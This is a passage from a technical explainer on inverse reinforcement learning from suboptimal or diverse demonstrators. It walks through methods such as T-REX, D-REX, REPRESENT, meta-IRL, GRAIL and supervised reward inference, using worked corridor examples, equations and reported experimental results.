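The maximum is taken over everything a policy could achieve in the environment. A computer can check this with linear inequalities, by searching for a single table of state values that are at least as high as the best policy's and low enough to satisfy every limit.

For example, suppose the only decision is which drink to take, and the rewards for tea, coffee and water are non-negative and sum to 1. Ben takes tea half the time and water half the time, and his average loss compared with always taking the best drink is assumed to be at most 0.5. If coffee had a reward of 1, he would lose 1, so that possibility is ruled out. If tea or water had a reward of 1, he would lose 0.5, so both possibilities remain. Carol takes tea half the time and coffee half the time, with the same limit. If water had a reward of 1, she would lose 1, so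 that possibility is ruled out too.

A new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when some reward still in it would make that demonstrator's loss exceed its limit. A second person who drank like Ben would therefore add nothing. Kim and colleagues also give a test that is easier to check. Let $\alpha$ be the share of time that the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and let $|\mathcal{Z}|$ be the number of pairs already visited. The set must shrink if

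$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{Z}|}$$

For Carol this is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so she fails the easy test even though she shrinks the set. The test becomes very strict in larger environments, because $|\mathcal{Z}|$ can reach hundreds of pairs.

### Two guarantees and what they leave open

Suppose the limits are honest, in the sense that they exclude no correct reward. Kim and colleagues measure what remains unsettled by a *gap*, the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. Their first guarantee is that

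$$\text{Gap} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\epsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \epsilon \big\}$$

where $d^*$ is the behaviour of the optimal policy, and $(d, \epsilon)$ can be any weighted mix of the demonstrators and their limits. The gap is small if some mix of demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has a low limit.

The second guarantee doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It requires that, for every wrong reward under which the optimal policy would lose more than $\delta$, some demonstrator has a loss within $\delta$ of its limit under a correct reward and falls further behind the optimal policy under the wrong one. That demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds its limit, which rules out the wrong reward. The gap is therefore at most $\delta$.

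But a small gap doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose the only two drinks are tea and coffee, and tea is truly better. One expert takes tea 99% of the time and has an error limit of 0.01, while a hundred novices always take coffee and have an error limit of 1. A maximum-entropy fit with $\beta = 1$ for everyone gives coffee the whole reward. Using the error limits instead works much better, because they allow coffee to be worth at most about 0.01 more than tea.

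Someone still has to choose one reward from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a poor baseline, such as random choice. Since most demonstrators here take coffee, this rule makes coffee worth slightly more than tea. Although the gap is only 0.01, a policy trained on that reward would always take coffee and lose everything under the true reward. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) avoids choosing one reward by training a policy against a set of candidates.

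For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single portal, so nobody came close to optimal. They gave every demonstrator a limit of 0.1. The table shows the loss of the optimal policy under the recovered reward:

| Demonstrators | Limits, 1 demonstrator | Limits, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
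|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five calculator tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. Both experiments support the claim that partial experts can complement one another, but they score the recovered reward directly, so they don't test the problem in the coffee example.

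### When the declared limit is too small

If the limit is too small, it excludes the correct reward and neither guarantee holds. If Ben's limit were 0, only rewards that make tea and water equally good could remain. Even if Ben truly preferred tea, the observer would rule that out and interpret his mistakes as what he wanted.

Worse, the constant reward satisfies any set of limits, so the program always finds a solution, even when the limits are wrong. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching constraint violations and performance on validation data. But checking performance requires some other source of information about the task.

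Comparisons can expose the mistake. If somebody reports that Carol does better than Ben by at least 0.1, the reward that gives all drinks the same value no longer fits. Limits that contradict the report can leave no solution, which at least shows that something is wrong.

### How much a label tells

Labels replace assumptions about the demonstrator with information about the task. Take the ten-step recording that ends in cell 7, and suppose that the goal could be any cell and nobody knows how the demonstrator errs. The recording itself rules out only the cells that the demonstrator visited. If a rater judges attempts by how close they end to the goal, different labels leave these possibilities:

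| Label on the recording | Possible goals |
|---|---|
| None | 0–4, 8, 9, 10 |
| "This attempt failed" | 0–4, 8, 9, 10 |
| "It went better than one that ended in cell 3" | 8, 9, 10 |
| "It covered 67% of the distance" | 8 |
| The instruction "Go to cell 8" | 8 |

A success label on a walk that ended in cell 8 would also resolve the ambiguity here. In a kitchen, a success label would leave more ambiguity, because the final state of a successful attempt includes many things nobody asked for.

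*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes how Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) used labels that mark demonstrations as successful or failed. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successful demonstrations and don't match those of the failed ones. If successful and failed walks both pass through cells 6 and 7 but only the successful ones reach cell 8, the difference suggests that the task involves reaching cell 8. This would be misleading if the successful walks also happened to share something irrelevant, such as a slower pace.

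### T-REX: learning from rankings

The method of Brown and colleagues, called T-REX, needs a ranking of the trajectories but no actions and no hand-made features. A network gives each state a reward, and the predicted return $\hat{J}(\tau)$ is the sum over a trajectory. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{\exp \hat{J}(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat{J}(\tau_i) + \exp \hat{J}(\tau_j)}$$

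where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. The all-zero reward predicts a coin toss for every pair and so loses to any reward that gets the order right. To get more training examples from a few demonstrations, Brown and colleagues mostly compare short pieces of trajectories. They then train a policy on the learned reward.

The aim is to do better than any of the demonstrations. If a robot that staggers three metres ranks above one that staggers two, the network may learn that further is better and reward ten metres, which it has never seen. Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, with demonstrations from half-trained programs ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, including these:

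| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero (the exception) | 13,235 | 0 |

In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the policy found a trick, absent from the demonstrations, that it could repeat to score points. Brown and colleagues could diagnose these mismatches only because they had the true scores, which someone with a new task would not have.

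Rankings based on true scores are also unusually accurate. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to rank the Atari videos, the workers ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly across the eight games, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of them. But the workers had read a short description of each game's goal, so their rankings conveyed part of a direct specification that Brown and colleagues already had.

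Correct rankings can still mislead if an important comparison is missing. Kim and colleagues construct a case that fits the three drinks, where tea is best and water is worst. Two people who drink coffee 97% of the time and tea 3% of the time each rank above a water drinker. A tea drinker also ranks above the water drinker, but nobody compares the tea drinker with the two coffee drinkers. If the rewards must sum to 1, T-REX gives the whole reward to coffee, because that best explains two of the three comparisons.

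### Rankings without a rater

Brown and colleagues also replaced the ranking with the order in which a learning program had produced the trajectories, assuming that later attempts were better. On most of the simulated walking tasks, this worked about as well as true rankings. The method requires recordings of a demonstrator improving at the task, and it would rank the trajectories incorrectly if the demonstrator was getting tired.

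D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published in 2020, works without such a history. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the method trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds random noise to that policy, ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noise, and trains a reward as T-REX does. This replaces the rater with an assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance. If a demonstrator whose goal is cell 8 always heads for cell 2, noise makes the copied policy reach cell 8 more often, but D-REX ranks those walks lower.

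Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, criticise D-REX as brittle when the noisy policy reaches situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. They build on self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), a 2021 refinement that infers a rough reward from the demonstrations and uses it to estimate the return at each noise level. SSRR then fits an S-shaped curve to these estimates and trains a new reward network to match the curve. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward and, unlike a ranking, shows how much performance drops with noise.

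### Demonstrators with different strategies

Adding noise doesn't help when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. One person may push a kettle by its body and another by its handle, and a method that pools their recordings may mistake the difference in style for a difference in quality. REPRESENT, the method of Xue and colleagues, splits the reward for strategy $i$ into a shared part and a part for that strategy alone:

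$$R_i = R_0 + \alpha_i \tilde{R}_i$$

It runs the first two stages of SSRR separately for each strategy and then trains all the reward networks together. One term in the loss fits each combined reward to its noise curve. Another keeps the strategy rewards small, so that as much of the reward as possible goes into $R_0$. A third trains each strategy's reward to distinguish that strategy's demonstrations from the others. The method needs each demonstration labelled with its strategy, but it doesn't need the demonstrations ranked.

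On three simulated robot tasks, $R_0$ had a correlation of 0.93 to 1.00 with the true reward. SSRR and D-REX, trained on the pooled demonstrations, reached at most 0.82. A policy trained on $R_0$ scored 21% more than the average demonstration in the hopping task and nearly three times as much as the average demonstration in a running task.

However, $R_0$ may not isolate the task as cleanly as the equation suggests. In the running task, the policies trained on the two combined rewards scored 3,930 and 3,861 on the true reward, while the policy trained on $R_0$ scored 3,540. If $R_0$ were simply the task, adding a preference for one style should not raise the score. With human demonstrations of the kettle task, the policies for the two strategies were only about 1% and 3% better than the demonstrations, though the policy for $R_0$ improved more clearly on both sets of demonstrations. The method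 also cannot recognise a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

### Assuming that the task is to reach a goal

The observer can also narrow the set of rewards that demonstrators might be pursuing. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) consider only rewards for reaching a particular state $g$. This excludes the all-zero reward and potential shaping, and the observer has to infer a state instead of a whole reward function.

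The state where the demonstrator spends most time is not necessarily the goal. As Wantlin and colleagues point out, someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding doesn't like flights twice as much as weddings. They assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator, which gives

$$P(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(g)\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big)$$

The term $Z_g$ corrects for how easy each goal is to reach, as it did for the station and the park, but it is hard to compute. Wantlin and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the goal from a trajectory. To generate the training trajectories, an agent explores a simulated environment, sets itself goals in places it has rarely visited, and practises reaching them. Given a new demonstration, the network infers the goal, and the agent goes there without further training.

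The inferred goals are provably correct if the demonstrator is a maximum-entropy agent and the practice has produced an optimal policy. In simulation, the method consistently imitated experts better than a leading alternative that infers more general rewards. But most of those experts were goal-reaching policies trained with a closely related algorithm, so the assumption about behaviour was nearly true.

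Some tasks fit the restriction only if the state description includes enough detail. When the task was to run fast or jump high, Wantlin and colleagues had to add height and velocity to the possible goals. A state can't express "carry the soup without spilling any" unless it records what happened on the way. Without that record, the method would still return some goal for the demonstration.

The network needs no human labels because the agent chose the goal before each practice run, so the reward for every run is known. But the runs show only how this agent pursues a goal. Learning from data how a clumsy or misinformed person pursues one requires recordings of such people doing tasks with known rewards.

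## Learning from tasks whose reward is known

Suppose a researcher tells each of a hundred people which cell of the corridor to walk to, and records their walks. Ninety go to the right cell and ten go to its mirror image. The researcher can then estimate $q$, the share of people who head for their goal, at about 0.9, give or take 0.06, without assuming that people are competent. If only ten had gone to the right cell and ninety to its mirror image, the researcher would have learned that a later walker's goal is probably the mirror image of the cell they reach.

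*Known-reward tasks* provide both the behaviour and the reward behind it. A hundred trajectories with unknown goals could not replace them, because nobody would know which of those trajectories were suboptimal.

Several earlier projects used known rewards to fit a few parameters in a hand-written model of behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), whom Schwarzer and colleagues cite, inferred what people believed about how their environment would respond to their actions. Milliken and Hollinger (2017) estimated drivers' expertise and needed to know only part of the reward, namely that hitting obstacles is bad. But a hand-written model can represent only the kinds of error its designer thought of. Later methods learn more of the link between reward and behaviour from data.

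### Many tasks without their rewards

Recordings of many tasks are useful even without rewards, because they show which goals are common. For example, the recording that ends in cell 7 after two steps to the right fits cells 8, 9 and 10 equally well as goals. If competent demonstrators in earlier tasks had gone to cell 8 eighteen times and to cells 9 and 10 once each, the probability that the goal is cell 8 would be 0.9. *Meta-inverse reinforcement learning* (meta-IRL) learns this kind of background knowledge and uses it to infer a new reward from very few demonstrations.

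Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store the background knowledge in the starting parameters $\theta$ of a reward network. They split each training task's demonstrations into two groups. One group serves to adjust the network by a small step:

$$\phi_{\mathcal{T}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{train}}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)$$

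Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is minus the log probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model. The other group tests the adjusted reward, and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the test losses, added up over all tasks, as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}}(\phi_{\mathcal{T}})$$

The resulting $\theta$ is a starting point from which a few steps lead to a good reward for each task, though it need not be a good reward for any one task itself. Taking only a few steps effectively rules out rewards that are many steps away, which is why Xu and colleagues compare the starting point to a prior. Training takes a lot of computation because every step requires the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward.

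Xu and colleagues' method needs demonstrations grouped by task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations of several tasks without labels showing which belong together. One network maps a demonstration $\tau$ to a task variable $m$, which in a maze might encode the position of the goal. A reward network then takes $m$ along with the state and action. During training, a policy that receives $m$ is trained to produce trajectories like the demonstration, while a classifier built from the reward network is trained to tell the two apart.

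This training does not force the reward network to use $m$, so the network could learn one reward for all tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term that favours rewards for which $m$ can be inferred from the resulting trajectories. After training, the system can infer the reward for a new task of a similar kind from a single demonstration.

Both methods assume that demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which builds on methods like that of Yu and colleagues, also assumes that each task's trajectories come from an expert policy. The maximum-entropy model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If everyone who wants cell 8 walks to cell 2, meta-IRL infers the wrong goal in every training task. It also learns a prior in favour of cell 2, which grows stronger with each further task.

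### Learning how the demonstrator plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use known rewards to learn the behaviour model. Their Algorithm 1 trains a network $f_\theta$ that takes a map $w$ of the environment and a reward $r$, and outputs the probability of each action in each state. They call the network a differentiable planner because one can calculate how a small change in the reward would change the predicted actions.

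The network is modelled on *value iteration*, a standard way to compute an optimal policy. Value iteration repeatedly updates each cell's value from the values of its neighbours. A reward in cell 8 first raises the values of cells 7 and 9, then that of cell 6, and so on outwards. The planner of Shah and colleagues does ten rounds of updates, but learns from data how to combine the neighbours' values. If the learned weights make values fade quickly with distance, for example, the planner's choices resemble those of a person who gives little weight to distant rewards.

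Algorithm 1 has two steps. It first adjusts the planner until its predictions match the observed policies $\pi_i$ on the known-reward tasks:

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(w_i, r_i), \pi_i\big)$$

Then it freezes the planner and adjusts the reward until the predictions match a new policy $\pi$ whose reward is unknown:

$$r = \arg\min_{r'} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w, r'), \pi\big)$$

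The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between predicted and observed actions. Suppose the training data come from people who always head for the mirror image of their goal. Given a reward in cell 8, the trained planner predicts moves to the left. Now suppose a new person walks right. The second step starts from an arbitrary guess at this person's reward. Raising the reward in cell 8 makes the predictions worse and raising it in cell 2 makes them better, so the search moves the reward to cell 2.

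Shah and colleagues tested this on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward. They simulated the demonstrators, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting. For each type of demonstrator, they trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies.

They also tried doing without known rewards by assuming that demonstrators are close to optimal. This version first trains a planner to copy an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. It did almost as well as Algorithm 1, probably because most of the simulated demonstrators were close to optimal. Without that starting point, the inferred rewards led to only about 3% of the available reward. This is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behaviour.

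The second step of Algorithm 1 searches for a reward that makes the learned planner act like the demonstrator, so it can infer the wrong reward where that planner is inaccurate. When the demonstrator was optimal, inferring rewards with an exact planner preserved 98.1% of the possible return, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning people's biases was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner.

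They also call it a very strong assumption that a person has the same bias in every task. People probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task, so a planner trained on how someone drives may be bad at predicting how they cook.

### One policy for each goal

If there are only a few possible goals, the observer can learn separately how people pursue each one. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. The grocery is equally far whether she first walks north or east, but she likes the park to the north and nearly always goes that way. When she sets off east, an observer who assumes only that she takes a shortest route finds both destinations equally likely. But if earlier recordings show that she starts east on one grocery trip in ten and on five work trips in ten, the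 odds are 5 to 1 that she is going to work.

GRAIL takes demonstrations grouped by goal and trains one policy $\pi_g$ for each goal $g$ to imitate them. It scores a new trajectory by how far its actions $a_t$ are from those of the policy, and picks the goal with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(g) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

The demonstrations need goal labels but no reward values. If people who want cell 8 always walk to cell 2, the policy for cell 8 learns to walk left, and a new person walking left gets the correct label.

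Elhadad and colleagues built a grid version of the park example and showed each method the first 20–40% of a route. GRAIL identified every goal correctly, while a method that learns an optimal policy for each goal did no better than guessing. This was an easy case for GRAIL because the two preferred routes differ from the first move.

A harder test had six possible goals and showed the first 30% of each route. When the simulated walkers made needless turns, the simplest version of GRAIL had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the method that assumes optimality. When the walkers took the shortest path, GRAIL scored 0.79 and the other method 0.87. Assuming optimality therefore helps when the assumption is true, especially since GRAIL had only seven training demonstrations per goal.

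GRAIL needs a complete list of goals, with separate demonstrations and a separate policy for each. If the list contains only cells 2 and 8, GRAIL will assign one of them to someone who wants cell 10. No complete list exists for a robot arm that may have to put an object anywhere above a table. The score also isn't a probability, so it doesn't show how certain the answer is.

### Learning the inverse directly

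Supervised reward inference (SRI), the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, trains a network to predict the reward directly from trajectories. In the corridor, this amounts to counting. Suppose 100 people each did one task with a known reward. The goal was cell 8 for 80 of them and cell 2 for the other 20, and nine in ten headed for their goal. Of the 80 people whose goal was cell 8, 72 walked to cell 8 and 8 to cell 2. Of the 20 whose goal was cell 2, 18 walked to cell 2 and 2 to cell 8.

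| Where the person walked | Goal was cell 8 | Goal was cell 2 | Share who walked to their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 8 | 72 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Cell 2 | 8 | 18 | 0.69 |

The last column gives the probability that a new person wants the cell they walk to. It combines how reliable people are with how common each goal is, and the observer can get it without a planner or Bayes' rule.

Direct training can also pick up patterns that a single planner can't represent. Suppose each task comes with three walks by the same person. Nine people in ten always head for the goal, and the rest always head for its mirror image. The two possible goals are equally common. A planner trained on all these people together gives the right direction a probability of 0.9 on each walk and treats the walks as independent, so three walks to cell 8 give odds of $9^3 = 729$ to 1 that cell 8 is the goal. The correct odds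 are 9 to 1, because the second and third walks add no information. If a network is trained on sets of three walks, nine in ten of the sets that end at cell 8 will be paired with cell 8 as the goal, which matches the correct odds.

Planners are especially poorly suited to modelling gestures. A customer points at a pastry to show that she wants it, not to reach it, so a planner can't easily derive the pointing from the pastry's value. SRI needs only examples of pointing paired with what people wanted. It also works without recorded actions, which GRAIL and the method of Shah and colleagues both need.

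### The training data

Each training task in SRI has a set of trajectories, which identify the task, and a set of states labelled with their rewards. The labelled states don't have to come from the trajectories, but they should cover the states that a policy trained on the learned reward will visit. If the goal is cell 8 and every trajectory leads to cell 2, labelling only the visited cells would give the network only zeros, so it would never learn that cell 8 has a reward.

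Schwarzer and colleagues used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the "reach" task the gripper must move to a point in space, and in "pick-place" it must carry an object there. They normally trained on 1,280 tasks, each with its own randomly placed goal, 100 trajectories and 10,000 labelled states. Producing these 12.8 million labels took almost no effort because the simulator calculates the reward of any state.

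The arm collected states by reaching for random places on and around the table while opening and closing its gripper. For pick-place, a fifth of the states came from a scripted controller that carried the object to random positions. These positions were unrelated to the task's goal, so the choice of states couldn't reveal it.

The pick-place reward includes a large bonus for success and smaller amounts for approaching and grasping the object. Errors on the bonus dominated the loss, so the network learned the smaller amounts poorly, and policies trained on its rewards often failed to grasp the object. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore gradually raised the share of carrying states from 5% to 20% during training.

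The network must also receive everything that the reward depends on. Meta-World's reward depends partly on where the gripper and the object started, which the usual state description leaves out. Two identical inputs could therefore have different labels, so Schwarzer and colleagues added the starting positions to the state.

### The training loop

The network predicts the reward of a state $s$ in two stages:

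$$\psi = f(\{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N\}), \qquad \hat{r}(s) = g(s, \psi)$$

The task encoder $f$ turns the trajectories into a list of numbers $\psi$, and the reward model $g$ uses $\psi$ to judge the state. The state has to be an input because a reward function for a robot arm covers infinitely many states, and the network couldn't list a reward for each. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of 16 tasks.
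2. Pick some of each task's trajectories at random and compute $\psi$ from them.
3. Predict the reward of each labelled state.
4. Average the squared differences between the predictions and the true rewards.
5. Adjust $f$ and $g$ together to reduce that average.

Suppose a task has a reward of 1 in cell 8, but its trajectories all go to cell 2. An early version of the network predicts 0.7 for cell 2 and 0.2 for cell 8. The squared errors are 0.49 and 0.64, and training lowers the prediction for cell 2 and raises the one for cell 8. After many tasks like this, the network predicts a reward on the right whenever people walk left, without an explicit model of how they walk.

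The random choice in the second step gives the network many different samples of evidence about the same task. Because the network is trained with squared error, it predicts an average of the rewards for several goals when the evidence fits all of them.

### The network

SRI's network has four parts:

| Part | Input | Output | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory transformer | One trajectory | 100 numbers | Once per trajectory |
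| Set transformer | The encodings of all trajectories | 256 numbers ($\psi$) | Once per task |
| State encoder | One state | 100 numbers | For every state judged |
| Reward network | $\psi$ and the encoded state | One reward | For every state judged |

A *transformer* processes a list of items by *attention*, which updates each item using a weighted mixture of the others, with learned weights. The order of items in a trajectory matters because walking from cell 5 to cell 7 suggests a different goal from walking back, even though both walks cover the same cells.

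The order in which the trajectories are given should not matter. Ten recordings can be put in 3,628,800 orders, all of which carry the same evidence. An ordinary network would have to learn this from examples. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network that gives the same output for every order by design. It also accepts any number of items, so it can handle one recording or a hundred.

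The set transformer also has to combine weak evidence from several trajectories. In one of the hardest conditions, the arm heads for a random place instead of the goal at 87% of its steps, so a single trajectory gives only a rough idea of the goal. Attention can adjust each trajectory's encoding using the others before the network combines them. In another condition, the gripper draws a circle around the mirror image of the goal but can't always reach the far side. The average of its positions is then off-centre, and the network has to infer the centre from the shape.

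The state encoder and the reward network are small by comparison. They run at every step of policy training, which takes 5 million steps for reach and 10 million for pick-place. A hundred noisy trajectories of 150 steps contain about 15,000 observations, and processing them again for every reward would be wasteful. Since the goal doesn't change while the policy trains, the network computes $\psi$ once and reuses it. In the reach tasks, Schwarzer and colleagues also gave $\psi$ to the policy as an input so that one policy could serve many goals.

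For the grids of Shah and colleagues, Schwarzer and colleagues used a different network, a U-Net, which turns one image into another. Its input is a complete policy instead of a set of trajectories, given as the demonstrator's action probabilities in each square. Its output is the reward of each square.

### Would a simple sum do?

Adding up the trajectory encodings would also ignore order and accept any number of recordings. In the corridor, a sum is exact when the recordings are independent, because each ten-step recording multiplies the odds by 2.25 and so adds $\log 2.25 \approx 0.81$ to the log odds. Three recordings add up to 2.43, or odds of 11.4 to 1.

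A well-known result from 2017, called Deep Sets, generalizes this. As *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) states it, any continuous function that ignores the order of a fixed number of items can be approximated as closely as desired by

$$\rho\Big(\sum_i \phi(x_i)\Big)$$

where $\phi$ encodes each item and $\rho$ processes the total. In the corridor, $\phi$ gives the logarithm of the odds from one recording and $\rho$ turns the total into a reward. The sum can even handle the three walks by one person, if $\rho$ learns not to let the odds rise above 9 to 1. But *Efficient Transformers* (2020) cautions that it is unclear how well networks of this form fit real tasks. The theorem doesn't say how much data it takes to find a suitable $\phi$ and $\rho$.

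Schwarzer and colleagues tested this by replacing the set transformer with a sum of the trajectory encodings. They used the reach task with 87% random steps and varied the number of demonstrations. They also tested two variants of SRI that learn from other labels. *Supervised goal inference* predicts the coordinates of the goal, and *supervised action inference* predicts the best action in each state.

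The set transformer did better than the sum for SRI and for action inference, but only slightly when there were many demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues mention unpublished results in which the gap was larger with less training data. That would make sense if the sum can represent the right answer but needs more examples to find it. However, the random steps in this test were independent, which is where a sum should work best, so the test doesn't show how well a sum would work when several demonstrations share the same mistake.

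Goal inference did exceptionally badly when it summed the encodings of 100 demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the size of the sum is the cause. If each encoding is slightly too large, adding a hundred of them produces a large error in the predicted coordinates. SRI is less sensitive to this because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

Averaging would limit the size but discard how many recordings there were. One ten-step recording and three of them both have an average log odds of 0.81, although the correct odds are 2.25 to 1 and 11.4 to 1. Schwarzer and colleagues avoided averaging for this reason, although the loss would not have mattered in their experiments because all the sets in a comparison had the same number of recordings.

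The two variants need labels that are often harder to get than rewards. Goal inference requires knowing in advance that a few numbers, such as coordinates, describe every possible task. Action inference requires someone who knows the best action in any state, down to the movements of the robot's joints, and the resulting policy can't do better than that person. The policy also stops working if the robot's controls change, whereas one can train a new policy on SRI's reward.

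### What an instruction would change

An instruction needs a simpler task encoder than a set of recordings does. "Go to cell 8" is a single sequence of words, so the encoder doesn't have to pool several inputs. A second instruction would usually repeat the first, while a second ten-step recording raises the odds for cell 8 from 2.25 to 1 to about 5 to 1. A language model has also learned what most of the words mean before it sees any robot data. SRI's encoders start without this knowledge, and they can learn only from the known-reward tasks that circling an empty spot means the goal is on the other side of the table.

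If $\psi$ came from an instruction, the state encoder, the reward network and the squared error could all stay the same. The architecture therefore differs mostly in the task encoder, and the training loop is ordinary supervised learning in both cases, although Schwarzer and colleagues write that unlabelled trajectories demand a different architecture and training algorithm. The training data differ more, because SRI needs new behaviour for every new goal and can't get extra examples by swapping instructions.

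### What SRI requires

The first difficulty is obtaining known rewards. A simulator provides them without extra work, but with real people somebody has to know what each person wanted. The researcher in the corridor knew because she had told everyone where to walk. In that case, SRI still requires direct specification, but for the training tasks instead of the new one. This is worthwhile if many new tasks will follow, or if the people in them can't or won't say what they want.

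Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI on demonstrations from scripted controllers in Meta-World and simulated planners on the grids, not on recordings of people. They also leave open how to train SRI when the rewards are estimated, for example from a few annotations or from people's facial expressions.

SRI also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. The training data may mix many kinds of demonstrator without identifying them, but the mixture must stay the same. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, SRI's policies approach the best that the trajectories allow, given this condition and others on the network and the data.

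Assigning goals could break this requirement, because people told to walk to a cell may walk more directly than people with goals of their own. Suppose two goals are equally common, and nine in ten instructed walkers head for their goal but only six in ten of the others do. After a walk to cell 8, a network trained on the instructed walkers would give a 90% probability that cell 8 was the goal, when the correct figure for someone with their own goal is 60%.

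The network also learns how common each goal was in training. In the example with 80 tasks for cell 8 and 20 for cell 2, a walk to cell 2 implied a 0.69 probability that cell 2 was the goal. If the two goals later become equally common, that probability should rise to 0.9, but the network still uses 0.69. An observer with a separate planner could keep the planner and change only the prior. With SRI, someone would have to notice the change and retrain the network. The network's output would not reveal the change, because it predicts a reward for any trajectories it receives.

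## What the training objective makes the model infer when the goal is ambiguous

If the demonstrator steps towards its goal with probability 0.6, then given the ten-step recording that ends in cell 7, the goal is cell 8 with probability 9/13 (about 0.69) and cell 2 with probability 4/13. More training can't change these probabilities, because the recording doesn't contain enough information to identify the goal. A network like SRI's must still output one number for the reward in each cell, and the loss function determines which number.

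### Squared error produces an average

Suppose this recording turns up in thousands of training tasks. The reward in cell 8 is 1 in nine thirteenths of them and 0 in the rest. If the network predicts $c$ for cell 8, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{9}{13}(1-c)^2 + \tfrac{4}{13}c^2$$

This is 0.31 at $c = 1$ and 0.25 at $c = 0.5$. It is lowest, at 0.21, when $c = 9/13$. More generally, for any state $s$ and any set of trajectories $\tau$,

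$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c - R(s))^2 \mid \tau\big] = \big(c - \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid \tau]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[R(s) \mid \tau]$$

The network can't affect the variance, so it minimises the loss by predicting $\mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid \tau]$, the *posterior mean reward*. This is the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities given the trajectories. Here it is 0.69 in cell 8, 0.31 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere, which matches neither task's reward function.

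Training with absolute error instead would give the median reward, which is 1 in cell 8 and 0 elsewhere. But the median can be useless. Suppose a recording shows an optimal demonstrator taking two steps right, which leaves cells 8, 9 and 10 equally likely to be the goal. Each of these cells has a reward of 0 in two of the three possible tasks, so the median is 0 everywhere, and the network would output an all-zero reward. The definition of SRI allows any regression loss, but Schwarzer and colleagues prove their guarantee for squared error.

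### Why the average is enough to choose a policy

When the goal is uncertain, a sensible policy is one with the highest expected return over all the candidate rewards. Such a policy is called *Bayes-optimal*. Finding it might seem to require testing every policy against every candidate, but Ramachandran and Amir showed that the mean reward is enough when there are finitely many states. Schwarzer and colleagues extend the result to infinitely many. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and $\bar{R}$ for the posterior mean reward. Then

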